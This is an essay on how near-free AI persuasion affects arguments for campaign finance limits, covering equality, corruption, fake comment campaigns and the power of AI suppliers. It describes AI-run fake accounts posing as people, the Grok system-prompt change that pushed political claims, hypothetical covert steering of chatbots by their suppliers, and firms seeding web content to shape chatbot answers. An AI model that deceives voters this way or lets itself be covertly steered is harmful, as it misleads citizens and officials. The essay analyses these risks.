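AI narrows differences in talent more than differences in wealth. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters in typed conversations, so someone who has never argued in public can use it to write a more persuasive case than a champion would write alone. Skill with words therefore matters less, though fame, trust and charm in person remain unequal.

Suppose a town of 100,000 adults is about to vote on a ballot measure. Every resident has an equally good AI advocate that argues for their views for free, but getting a message to another resident costs 5 cents. A thousand people spend $50 each. Ruth, who cares about the measure exactly as much as they do, spends $100,000.

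Ruth's advocate sends 2 million messages, or 20 for every adult in town. The thousand others send 1 million in total. Ruth accounts for two-thirds of all the messages, and each of the others accounts for about one in 3,000.

Without AI, someone could defend part of this gap by saying that Ruth had better arguments or had worked harder on them. In this town she has neither advantage, so the whole gap comes from money. This gives Rawls, Cohen and Kolodny a clearer complaint than they have in an ordinary election, where wealth, skill and effort are hard to separate. A spending cap would also take less from Ruth than it once would have, because she could still make every argument as well as anyone can and would lose only the repetition and extra reach.

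The residents might use their advocates to filter incoming messages as well as to write their own. If an advocate passed on only arguments its owner had not yet heard, Ruth's twentieth message would be worthless, and most of her $100,000 would buy nothing. That would do more for equality than a cap, but it would also give a great deal of power to the company that built the advocates, since its software would determine which arguments counted as new.

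People would also still be unequally organized. The thousand residents could coordinate their messages so that each voter received ten different arguments instead of ten versions of the same one, but they would first have to find each other and agree. A union or a church already has a list of members who trust it, which AI can't quickly produce. Most people who favor equal opportunity accept influence that comes from organizing because it depends mainly on numbers and effort, although Ruth could also hire organizers.

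### Equal budgets and a million accounts

Now suppose that everyone in Hale's state has exactly $50 to spend on politics. Owen, a retired programmer, spends his on setting up a million social media accounts. AI writes a different political post for each one every day, and neither the platform nor its users can tell the accounts from real people. A million real residents also post about politics once a day, so Owen produces half of the state's political posts.

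Spending limits don't help here, because Owen has spent no more than anyone else. Someone who cares only about equal opportunity also has trouble explaining what he did wrong. Owen used skill and patience, which such a person accepts as fair sources of influence, and any resident with the same abilities could have done the same.

Part of the wrong is deception, because readers count the accounts as people and conclude that a million of their neighbors agree with Owen. If each account were labeled as Owen's, readers would no longer be fooled about his support, but he would still fill half the space in which residents talk to each other.

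The idea of a fair share of attention explains what is still wrong in that case. So does Wodak's view that the state should treat citizens as equal coauthors of the law. His theory is about the state's duties and does not imply that Owen is personally to blame, but it could justify a rule that gives each person one account. Such a rule is more like one person, one vote than like a limit on campaign spending.

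A consistent defender of equal opportunity could reply that the opportunity disappears if everyone uses it. If every resident ran a million accounts, nobody could find anything worth reading, and residents would be no more influential than before. The rule would then protect a forum that all of them need. This is a good reply, but it depends on the forum's limited space, so it rests on limited attention and hardly at all on wealth.

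### Letters that used to take effort

Treating motivation as a fair source of influence assumes that officials can see who is motivated. Letters, phone calls and volunteering used to help, because they take time. A person writes only if:

importance of the issue to the writer > effort of writing

Suppose a state senator must decide whether to support a dam that would flood the farms of 200 people and make electricity slightly cheaper for 5,000. If a letter takes an evening to write, most of the farmers write and hardly anyone else does, so the senator learns that the dam would seriously harm a small group. If AI can write the letters for free, the senator may receive 200 against the dam and 5,000 in favor. Every letter is honest, but together they now work like an opinion poll, which doesn't show how much more the farmers have at stake.

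That loss matters for equality because people without money can still offer effort. AI can also place phone calls and answer texts that volunteers once handled, so a candidate with many active supporters stands out less. But AI doesn't make a $7,000 donation any cheaper. If officials stop trusting signs of effort, money may become a clearer sign of how much people care, and one that poor people can't afford.

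Wodak cites research showing that motivation mostly explains who votes, while money and other resources explain much of the inequality in other forms of participation. With AI, someone who writes English badly or works two jobs can now send an official a clear letter. An equal-opportunity theorist should welcome that, even though officials learn less from each letter.

Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether officials can spot AI-written constituent letters, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health care and education. The researchers gave these to GPT-3, an early language model, as examples and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model,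 to about 7,200 state legislators.

Legislators replied to the AI's emails almost as often as to the students', with a difference of about 2 percentage points. The rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care, but the AI's emails got about 4 points fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some emails contained mistakes that revealed an AI had written them, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Today's models rarely make such errors.

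The experiment measured replies, and a reply may be a form letter from an assistant. Each legislator received only four or five emails, so the results show that a single AI letter can pass as genuine, but not that thousands of such letters would change a vote. The students also weren't real constituents writing about their own lives.

Mass comment campaigns existed before language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received 21.7 million. A campaign against the rules generated more than 8 million, and a college student who supported them used a script to submit about 7 million. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total, so the manipulation was easy to see. A language model can write millions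 of differently worded comments, which would make this kind of manipulation harder to see.

Something like that may have affected a decision in Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. Canary Media reported that the board received more than 20,000 opposing comments and rejected the rules seven to five. A Los Angeles Times investigation found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign.

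District staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, and at least three said they had not written to the agency or knew nothing of the message, according to California Environmental Voters, an advocacy group that wants prosecutors to investigate. The total number of false comments is unknown, and some of the others named may have clicked a button to send text they agreed with. It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. One member switching sides would have tied it, so a small effect could have mattered, but the board also heard from industry and residents in other ways.

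Officials elsewhere have reported similar problems. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes public officials receiving masses of seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports on a Bloomberg analysis of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a retirement savings rule, some in the names of dead people. It is unknown whether AI wrote those comments, and people can forge signatures without it.

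Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the official count of comments on a federal rule without writing any. The form on regulations.gov, the site that collects them, asked how many people a comment represented and accepted any number up to 999,999. When Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a land management proposal, its count went from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a federal grants proposal that had really drawn about 164,000.

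Federal law gives agencies some protection because it doesn't require them to weigh the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle comments in government, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that agencies focus on the substance of each distinct argument. A million AI comments that make the same three points should therefore count as three points, although someone still has to find those points. Elected officials have no such rule, and they have more reason to count how many people support each position.

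Software that detects AI text won't solve this. Kreps and Kriner cite detectors that were right nearly 90 percent of the time, which would still misjudge about 2,000 emails in a batch of 20,000. Detecting AI use also doesn't show whether a letter is sincere, since a farmer may use AI to write what he believes. An office needs to know whether a real constituent endorses the message, and it can check by calling some of the senders, as the South Coast staff did.

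Kreps and Kriner expect officials to rely more on polls and town meetings. A well-run poll suits the ideal of equal influence because it gives every citizen the same weight, including people like Sandy who would never write. It is less good at measuring how strongly people feel. Attendance at a town meeting depends partly on how much people care, but also on whether they have a free evening and a car. Officials could also turn to people they already know, which would favor Ruth if she has met the senator at fundraisers.

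Some citizens may stop writing to officials if they think the officials will assume a machine wrote their letters. Researchers have planned a survey experiment on whether knowing about AI letters makes Americans less willing to contact politicians, according to the Social Science Research Council.

### Ortiz's paradox

The legal scholar Daniel Ortiz argued in 1998 that the equality argument conflicts with the democracy it is meant to protect. Money affects elections mostly by paying for messages. For that spending to matter, many voters must be what Ortiz called "civic slackers," people who decide somewhat carelessly and are swayed by whoever advertises most. But reformers also want government to reflect those voters' choices. If voters are too easily swayed to hear unlimited advertising, it is hard to see why anyone should trust them to vote.

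Ortiz did not conclude that reform was hopeless. According to Sheff, he thought reformers' assumptions might be elitist and encouraged reformers to state them openly. These assumptions are that many voters are careless and that voters ought to decide through independent deliberation.

Reformers can answer that their argument does not depend on voters being careless. A juror who hears twenty witnesses for one side and one for the other may weigh the testimony sensibly and still reach the wrong verdict. Courts limit how each side presents its case, and those limits do not insult jurors. Evidence from the 2020 presidential campaign fits this, since people responded most to information about the candidate they knew less about. A sensible person with little information would respond that way, and whoever supplies the information can then affect the result.

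AI makes this answer more convincing. The AI that beat the debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so a voter who spent one minute checking each would need more than half an hour afterwards. A voter who doesn't do that is short of time rather than lazy.

Other results from the same contest support Ortiz. The number of claims mattered more than the number of accurate ones, and people hardly noticed the false ones. Voters who respond to the amount of evidence without judging its quality are at least somewhat careless, and a cap on spending wouldn't make them more careful. It would only make it harder for one side to exploit their carelessness more than the other.

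Sheff takes the paradox further, arguing that if voters are poorly informed, equalizing money will make decisions worse, because it gives speakers more reason to mislead or helps the existing majority. His clearest target is a voucher system like the one Hasen proposed in 1996, in which the government gives every voter the same amount to donate. If 60 percent of voters already favor a position, its supporters will get about 60 percent of the voucher money, and the minority will have less chance to change anyone's mind.

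That is a problem for vouchers, but a cap doesn't allocate money in proportion to existing support. Sheff's argument also applies only to reformers who want equality because they expect wiser decisions. Kolodny and Wodak value equality for how it lets citizens relate to each other. They could accept Sheff's evidence and still object that Ruth gets 2 million messages while her neighbor gets a thousand, provided the extra messages give her more influence.

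### Political money as speech, and the press

Reformers reason that if everyone has one vote, nobody should have a million dollars' worth of campaigning. In *Political Money and Freedom of Speech* (1997), Kathleen Sullivan, a constitutional scholar at Stanford, challenged this comparison with voting. She argued that equality governs the act of voting but liberty governs the debate beforehand, where nobody expects speakers to be equally loud, clever or well known. She suggested that the best way to resolve the anomalies in American law might be to abolish contribution limits altogether. US courts reject attempts to equalize political influence for related reasons, while courts in Canada and Australia treat elections as needing fair rules for speakers too.

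Cheap persuasion helps Sullivan in one way, because anyone can now produce a good case and unlimited spending no longer keeps other people from having something persuasive to say. But in the town with equal advocates, Ruth's extra money buys her a larger share of a limited space without letting her express anything more. A rule against that resembles the time limits at a public meeting, which people accept without thinking anyone has lost the freedom to speak.

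Owen's accounts make her distinction between voting and debate less clear. His posts work by making readers overestimate how many people agree with him, and the comments submitted in other people's names in California misled a public board in the same way. Someone who values liberty in debate can still object to one person debating under a million names.

Another objection is that the equality argument would justify too many restrictions. A newspaper editor has far more political influence than an ordinary citizen, and so does a popular professor. McGinnis (2016) argues that if a legislature may limit wealthy donors because of their disproportionate influence, it could regulate the press or even academics for the same reason. This risk is serious because the politicians writing the rules would be regulating their own critics.

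Equal-opportunity theorists can reply that readers choose a newspaper, whereas an advertiser pays to interrupt people who came for something else. Influence that an audience grants freely is more like influence gained through eloquence than influence gained through wealth. This reply helps justify the influence of a writer who built an audience with good work, but it does much less to justify that of a billionaire who buys a newspaper that already has readers.

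Wodak relies on the limits of state power. A citizen whom nobody wants to hear can't demand that the state silence the podcaster Ezra Klein or make his listeners switch to a worse show, because that would violate freedom of speech. Wodak thinks citizens can still ask the state to weaken a culture that pays more attention to celebrities than to ordinary people. He admits that influence outside the voting booth is messier to regulate, and his defense depends on free speech rather than equality to protect the press.

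AI strengthens the objection about the press. Suppose the law capped Ruth's campaign spending but exempted news organizations, as campaign finance laws generally do. She could spend her $993,000 on a local news site, have AI write hundreds of articles a week about real events, and fill its opinion pages with praise for Hale. Few donors would have tried to get around a cap this way when a newsroom needed dozens of reporters. Exempting Ruth's site would defeat the cap, but excluding it would require officials to decide which publications are real news. The site would still need readers, which limits how much she could gain, but she might find some in a town that has lost its newspaper.

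### Which version becomes more convincing

Cheap persuasion strengthens the case for equal opportunity for political influence wherever money mainly buys reach, because it shrinks the differences that could justify a wealthy speaker's advantage. It weakens the case where money mainly kept poor candidates from running at all. Defenders of equal opportunity accept that more motivated people may have more influence, but AI makes motivation easy to fake, so their argument now depends more on officials and voters being able to recognize real motivation.

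Near-free AI persuasion changes little in the case for equal influence. Wodak's main example is voting, which depends mostly on whether people want to vote, and a free AI speechwriter doesn't give an alienated citizen a reason to vote. Under his theory, Ruth's advantage was already objectionable before AI made her arguments no better than anyone else's.

Near-free persuasion strengthens the idea of a fair share of attention the most, because attention remains scarce even when good messages cost nothing. Unlike equal opportunity, this idea explains the unfairness in both Ruth's town and Owen's state. But it gives less support to limits on money, since a million free accounts can take up as much attention as $1 million in ads. It is also the version of the equality argument most open to McGinnis's objection, because a legislature that tried to divide attention fairly would have to decide how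 much a newspaper may have.

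## The corruption argument when persuasion is cheap

The corruption argument concerns what officials do for the people who fund them, and it doesn't require a legislature to decide how much attention each speaker may have. But its defenders disagree about which dealings are corrupt, and near-free persuasion could end some of those dealings while leaving others unchanged.

### What counts as corruption

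Suppose Ruth and Hale agree that she will pay for his campaign and he will vote to keep her tax credit. That is quid pro quo corruption, which the Supreme Court described in *NRSC* as "dollars for political favors." If Ruth pays without a deal, but Hale returns her calls and ignores her neighbor's, she has undue influence.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig would object even if Hale never did Ruth a favor. He thinks members of Congress should depend on the people alone, and that Congress becomes corrupt when they also depend on the small minority who fund campaigns. This "dependence corruption," as he calls it, can happen even if every member is a decent person who is merely trying to win re-election.

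Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, describes a broader kind of corruption than bribery. A bribed official takes money for himself, performs a specific act in return, and intends the exchange. In institutional corruption, the official gains something useful mainly in politics, such as campaign funds. The donor usually gets access instead of a specific act, and nobody needs to have a corrupt motive. The arrangement is corrupt because it tends to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures. Thompson's main example is the Keating Five, five senators who took campaign money from the savings-and-loan entrepreneur Charles Keating and improperly intervened with regulators to help him. Senators are supposed to raise campaign money and help constituents, and at least some of the five didn't seem to have the usual motives of corrupt politicians.

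In *On Political Corruption*, Issacharoff (2011) wants reformers to stop trying to reduce political spending and focus on corruption in the policies government produces. His concern is clientelism, in which officials use public policy to reward the supporters who keep them in power. Hale would be corrupt in this sense if he wrote the tax credit to reward the business owners who elected him, however little his campaign cost. In a reply, Sachs (2011) suggests that protecting government from private influence may be too diffuse a goal, but thinks the law could at least try to stop officials from channeling public resources into self-sustaining political machines.

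Some scholars think much of the concern about corruption is really about inequality. David Strauss, a law professor, argued in 1994 that if everyone had the same amount to give, trading contributions for policy would look much like voting for candidates who promise what you want. Dawood (2014) divides ideas of corruption into those about inequality and those about abuse of power. She argues that even abuse of power is hard to distinguish from ordinary democratic politics, because politicians can legitimately seek political gain and respond to the people they represent.

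Strauss's claim fits undue influence well, since the complaint about Ruth's phone calls is that her neighbor can't get through. It fits dependence less well. In *What an Originalist Would Understand "Corruption" to Mean*, Lessig (2014) denies that his theory is a version of equality, and cheap persuasion could end dependence without ending inequality. Suppose AI made campaigning so cheap that Hale could pay for everything with $50 gifts. He would no longer depend on rich donors, so Lessig's complaint about him would no longer apply. Ruth could still buy two-thirds of the messages about a ballot measure, as she did in the town where everyone had an equally good AI advocate. A ballot measure has no candidate for her to corrupt, so only the equality argument would apply.

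### Whether candidates would still need donors

In her *NRSC* dissent, Justice Kagan wrote that the temptation to trade favors arises "in a world where campaigning for office is expensive." If campaigning became cheap, that temptation might disappear.

Suppose Hale needs 50,000 more votes and has raised $3 million from small donors. At $100 per persuaded voter, the votes cost $5 million, and he needs 286 donors like Ruth to give the full $7,000 each to cover the rest. At $10 per persuaded voter, the votes cost $500,000. His small donors have already covered that, so he can turn down Ruth's check and any request that comes with it.

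But his opponent pays $10 too. If she persuades ten times as many people with the same money, Hale has to persuade ten times as many to stay level, and he needs as much money as before. A simple model makes the point more exactly. Suppose each candidate's chance of winning equals his or her share of the messages voters receive. Because both pay the same price for a message, the price cancels out:

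Hale's chance = his spending / both candidates' spending

Suppose also that each would accept $20 million worth of fundraising effort for a guaranteed victory. Each then raises $5 million. At that point, another $100,000 would improve Hale's chance by about half a percentage point, which is worth about $100,000 of effort to him, so he has no reason to raise more. The result is the same whether a message costs $1 or a cent. The candidates would still have an even chance if they both stopped at $1 million, but then either could gain by raising more.

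In that model, cheap persuasion doesn't reduce candidates' demand for money. In practice, demand could fall if voters become saturated, because extra spending would then have almost no effect. There is little sign of that yet, since congressional candidates raised billions of dollars for 2026.

### What a $7,000 gift is worth

If the cost of persuading a voter falls from $100 to $10, the value of Ruth's $7,000 gift to Hale rises from 70 votes to 700. The gift may not become ten times as tempting, though, because a $50 gift also rises in value, from half a vote to five, and Ruth's gift remains the same share of everything Hale raises. Her leverage depends on how much one more gift would add once Hale has spent the rest of his money.

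The saturation formula from the earlier example can estimate this. Suppose messages could win over at most 200,000 people, and 10 million exposures would win over half of them. The table shows how many votes one more $7,000 gift adds for a candidate with $10 million and for one with $1 million.

| Price per exposure | Votes added for the $10 million candidate | Votes added for the $1 million candidate |
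|---|---|---|
| $10 | 12 | 14 |
| $1 | 35 | 116 |
| 10 cents | 12 | 350 |
| 1 cent | 1 | 116 |

A gift is most valuable to the richer candidate when an exposure costs about $1. When the price falls to 10 cents, the average cost of persuading a voter drops from $100 to $55, but the cost of persuading one more rises from about $200 to $600, because the most easily persuaded voters have already moved. The poorer candidate still has many reachable voters, so a gift is worth ten times as much to her at 10 cents as to the richer candidate at $1.

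At 5 cents, about the cost of a YouTube ad view, one more gift adds about 6 votes for the candidate with $10 million and about 310 for the candidate with $1 million. By this estimate, cheaper persuasion first makes donors more valuable and later less valuable, and the candidates with the least money depend on them longest. Those candidates are often challengers and people running for minor offices, whom reporters and prosecutors watch least.

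The formula leaves out the opponent's messages, which would keep additional votes worth pursuing for longer. It also counts only the votes a gift buys, and Hale may want the money for other reasons.

### Whether donors get more access

A candidate's need for money leads to corruption only if donors get something in return. Much of the research on whether they do must account for the fact that donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians prefer to meet people who agree with them.

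*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) avoided the problem with a randomized experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, emailed 191 House members from one party and asked each to meet about a dozen local people who supported a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who had agreed to attend had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described them as donors, and the emails to the other 127 described them as constituents. The requests were otherwise the same.

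| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but they met higher-ranking people. The differences in access to the chief of staff and above, and to senior officials as a whole, would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But a member or chief of staff met the group in only 8 of the 64 "donor" offices and 3 of the 127 "constituent" offices, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger than fivefold.

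The emails didn't say whether the donors had given to the member they wanted to meet, or how much. Kalla and Broockman suggest that members might hope for a first gift, or might want to keep a donor from funding an opponent. They think someone who hands over a large check in person probably gets at least as much attention. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, which is too few to show whether access changes policy.

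Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no such advantage for donors when they sent public-records requests to municipalities in five states. The results may differ because cities are legally required to answer records requests, while members of Congress can choose whom to meet. Access seems to depend on money mainly where officials can decide whether to grant it.

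Access is valuable because it comes early in the legislative process. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying data, describes it as a way to influence how bills are drafted and then amended in committee. But in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that arranging a meeting is not by itself an "official act" under federal bribery law. The extra meetings in the CREDO experiment look like undue influence, or what Thompson calls institutional corruption, rather than a quid pro quo, so they cannot justify limits in a US court.

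The experiment also suggests that cheap persuasion would not quickly end donors' advantage. The offices responded to the word "donors" without knowing what anyone's money could buy. If staff give time to donors out of habit, or because they assume money wins elections, they could keep doing so long after money stopped winning many votes.

### Why there is so little money in politics

The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1972 that if donors could buy policy, they should be spending far more. Campaigns then cost about $200 million, while government decisions were worth hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the same mismatch three decades later. Defense firms and their employees gave $13.2 million in the 2000 cycle, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense procurement. Dairy producers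 gave $1.3 million and later received price supports worth almost $1 billion.

The most extreme figures come from the sugar industry. One study of the 1985 farm bill estimated that a $3,000 gift from a sugar group almost guaranteed a member's vote, and that the sugar amendment, which passed 267 to 146, would have lost 203 to 210 without the gifts. If the estimate is right, the industry spent $192,000 on 64 votes and received more than $5 billion over five years.

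Most firms stay out, though investors would rush in if they could earn such returns. Around 2000, about 40 percent of the 500 largest US companies had no political action committee (PAC), the kind of fund companies and unions may use to give to candidates. Only 4 percent of PAC gifts to congressional candidates were close to the $10,000 legal maximum, and the average gift was $1,700.

Ansolabehere and colleagues then reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether gifts change votes in Congress. In three out of four estimates, PAC money had no significant effect or appeared to lose support. They also studied how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce from 1978 to 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while changing the member's party moved it by more than 30. When they compared members only with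 their own records in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that most people give to politics for the same reasons they give to charity: they care about the cause, friends ask them, and they can afford it. About 21 million Americans gave in the 2000 cycle, an average of about $115 each, and few of them could have expected a favor. On this view, interest groups have little leverage because politicians can raise enough from individuals, just as the candidate in the leverage example can refuse Ruth once small donors have covered his needs.

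That reasoning is weaker today than in 2003, because a few very large donors now supply much of the money that outside groups spend. Ansolabehere and colleagues dismissed models in which a few donors control the supply of campaign money, on the grounds that anyone could enter the market, but few people could have replaced one of the 25 largest donors in 2026.

Later work offers other reasons why interest groups might have real influence while giving little. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, argue that interest groups win support partly by threatening to fund a candidate's opponent. A threat that works requires no donation, so recorded contributions reflect only part of a group's influence. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, survey other channels, including lobbying, charitable giving, undisclosed political money, public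 advocacy and the mobilization of employees. A company with all these options may not need to give candidates much.

Thompson's distinction between access and action also helps to reconcile the evidence. Most contributors give to politicians who already share their positions, so a donor rarely needs to change a vote. He may instead want the politician to spend time on his issue, or to add a line to a bill without a separate vote on that line. Studies of House floor votes would miss both. The evidence against bought votes is fairly strong, but we can infer much less from it about what happens before a vote.

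### A better AI for one candidate

A supplier could help Hale without giving him any money. Suppose Hale plans to spend $2 million on AI conversations, and a supplier gives him free use of the most persuasive model in the November 2025 comparison while his opponent has the least persuasive. If votes rise in proportion to spending, the 1.6-to-1 difference in persuasiveness gives Hale the equivalent of another $1.2 million, while the supplier pays only for the computing.

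If Hale promises a vote in return, the exchange fits quid pro quo corruption, even though the Supreme Court describes such corruption in terms of dollars. Federal bribery law covers "anything of value," and campaign finance law counts in-kind gifts as contributions, though a model that nobody else can buy may be hard to price. Kagan's dissent gives another reason to treat such gifts like cash, quoting an earlier decision's view that paying a campaign's bills is "as useful to the candidate" as money.

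A supplier that asks for nothing is a harder case. Without an agreement there is no quid pro quo, but Hale still depends on the supplier in Lessig's sense, because it can cut off his access the day after a vote it dislikes, and both of them know it. This dependence could be stronger than dependence on donors. Ruth can't take back a check that Hale has spent, and he could replace her with another donor, but he might find no substitute for a model that is much better than the rest.

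Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce this danger by giving Hale an alternative. A rule that suppliers must sell to all candidates on the same terms would also reduce it. The danger would grow if one supplier's models became much more persuasive than the others, because only the candidates it favored would then have the best tool.

### The threat of a cheap hostile campaign

*Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2004), an early draft of the iceberg theory, shows how a threat could work in a close race. In an invented example, Ruth tells Hale and his opponent that if only one of them supports her tax credit, she will spend $1 million on that candidate's behalf, and otherwise she will spend nothing. Supporting the credit would lose a candidate 1 point with voters, and her spending would gain a candidate 3 points.

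If the opponent is against the credit, Hale gains 2 points by supporting it. If the opponent supports it, Hale falls 2 points behind unless he does too. The opponent faces the same choice, so both promise to keep the credit. The race is as close as it would have been without Ruth, and she keeps her $1 million.

AI would let many more people make such threats. In the earlier example of a race for county judge, free production cuts the total cost of an ad from $22,000 to $2,000. A threat that costs less to carry out is also easier to believe. Such a threat would be most frightening in primaries and minor races, where voters know little about the candidates, and fairly weak in a general election for the Senate, where late contact from campaigns has changed very few votes.

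Cheapness also limits how well threats work. If a hundred people can afford to attack a judge, some will threaten her for ruling one way and some for ruling the other, so giving in to one group doesn't protect her from the rest. She can also answer an attack as cheaply as her critics can make it. Threats work best when only one side of an issue is organized, as with a tax credit that matters a great deal to a few companies and very little to anyone else.

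Threats to campaign against an official don't fit quid pro quo corruption well. The official receives no money, and the Supreme Court has held that independent spending doesn't corrupt. Ruth might face prosecution if she explicitly promised not to attack Hale in exchange for a vote, since that promise could count as a thing of value. But unions and business groups openly warn politicians that they will campaign against them over a vote, and a law against such warnings would punish ordinary political pressure. In *NRSC*, the majority relied on disclosure of contributions and spending to expose corrupt deals, but a threat that succeeds leaves no payment to disclose.

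### Persuading an official's constituents

After the election, Ruth could ignore Hale and work on the people who elected him. AI persuasion suits this because she needs only a few hundred people to act. In one of the UK petition experiments, a short AI conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. If finding someone to talk to costs about as much as it did in the 2025 chatbot study, with computing included, each extra signature costs:

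$3.68 / 0.197 ≈ $19

At that price, $7,000 would buy about 375 signatures from real constituents. The estimate is optimistic, because the researchers paid people to take part and a call to a senator's office takes more effort than a signature. But even if each contact cost five times as much, Ruth would get about 75 people to contact Hale's office for the most she may legally give his campaign. Because the effects of persuasion fade, she would do best to run the conversations shortly before the Senate votes.

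This doesn't resemble a quid pro quo, because Ruth gives Hale nothing. If he changes his vote because constituents ask him to, he is doing what representatives are supposed to do. Nor is it corruption by Lessig's test, since Hale depends on the people alone, even though Ruth has paid to influence what they tell him. Those who object to genuine messages that Ruth has paid to prompt need the equality argument. Forged messages, however, would count as corruption on Thompson's account, because they subvert the procedure by which an official learns what constituents want.

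Ruth would come closest to a trade by offering Hale political protection. She could tell him that if he votes for the credit, she will pay for six weeks of AI conversations explaining to his constituents why he was right. Hale would exchange an official act for something he values, perhaps more than a $7,000 check. Judges who define corruption as dollars for political favors could still conclude that Ruth had paid only for her own speech to voters.

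## The companies that supply the AI

Every AI conversation Ruth pays for runs on a company's model, and that company decides what the model will say. If cheap persuasion weakens donors, some of their power could pass to the companies that supply the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to AI and both sides of a contest use the same system, the company that controls it could still tilt the result by deciding which positions its model will argue for.

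Suppose a county is voting on whether to allow a data center, and each campaign uses the same chatbot to talk with 10,000 voters. If the conversations raise support by 7.2 percentage points, each side gains 720 votes and the gains cancel out. Now suppose the chatbot's supplier tells it to avoid facts when it argues against data centers. A similar instruction in the 2025 Canadian election experiment cut one chatbot's gain from 7.2 points to 2.5. With the same drop, the opponents gain 250 votes, and the supplier has shifted the margin by 470 votes at no cost.

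The opponents can test a chatbot and switch to another, but a voter who asks one how to vote usually sees a single answer and has nothing to compare it with. Suppliers therefore probably have the most power in conversations that voters start. The contest between AI and human experts showed that voters are also poor at noticing false claims, so Hackenburg and colleagues expect the accuracy of AI persuasion to depend more on the people who build and deploy it than on audiences.

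They also list obstacles to AI persuasion, such as account verification, which can keep a campaign's AI from reaching voters. Account verification doesn't hinder a company whose chatbot voters already use.

### Instructions that steer answers

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk had made similar claims himself. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The company said the change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised to monitor its answers around the clock.

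The episode shows that someone who can edit a few lines of text can change what a chatbot tells a very large audience. Users noticed within hours, but mainly because the subject kept coming up in unrelated conversations. Steering limited to relevant questions is harder to spot. It may also have little effect, since covert steering changed only about 1 percent of votes in the eight-week experiment on basic income.

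A model can also favor one side without being instructed to. In the 2025 election experiments, chatbots arguing for Trump made less accurate claims than those arguing for Harris, across many companies' models. A supplier still affects the contest if it leaves such a difference alone, but to correct it, the supplier has to decide what a fair balance would be.

### Rules on campaign use

OpenAI's usage policies forbid people to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying. The Washington Post found in September 2026 that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for the company's subscriptions. The payments don't prove that anyone broke the rule, because a treasurer might use ChatGPT only to tidy a spreadsheet. But 87 percent of campaigns and strategists use AI in their work, according to a survey cited in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), so at least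 one of the 39 has probably used it to draft a speech or an ad.

OpenAI has enforced its rule in at least one prominent case. In January 2024 it suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. A super PAC supporting Phillips had commissioned the chatbot.

A ban that many campaigns break gives the supplier discretion over which ones to punish. It could cut off Hale a week before the election and leave his opponent alone, although both had broken the same rule. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. Even a consistently enforced ban hurts a campaign that can't afford copywriters more than one that employs a team of them.

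In August 2025 Anthropic replaced a broad ban on campaign content with narrower rules against deception and against targeting voters. It repeated the ban on deception in its October 2026 statement on the midterms. A candidate can get help with an honest speech, but Anthropic has to judge what counts as deceptive, and its judgment could favor one side.

### Ranking and delivery

Some suppliers also control who sees a message. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Musk controls both xAI and X. Such a company could help Hale by writing him better messages and showing them to more people. It can also profit without taking sides, because campaigns can use the money AI saves them to bid for its ad space.

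Meta removed political ads from some users' feeds in 2020, with no detectable effect on votes. The removal applied to both sides' ads, so it is weak evidence of what favoring one side would do.

### Campaigns that court the chatbots

Campaigns are also trying to influence chatbots from outside. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes a pitch that the Texas firm Visigent prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots to find, posts on YouTube and Reddit, and paid placements on sites that chatbots already cite. It would then track the chatbots' answers and change the content until the answers matched the candidate's platform. Fees for this kind of work range from hundreds to tens of thousands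 of dollars a month.

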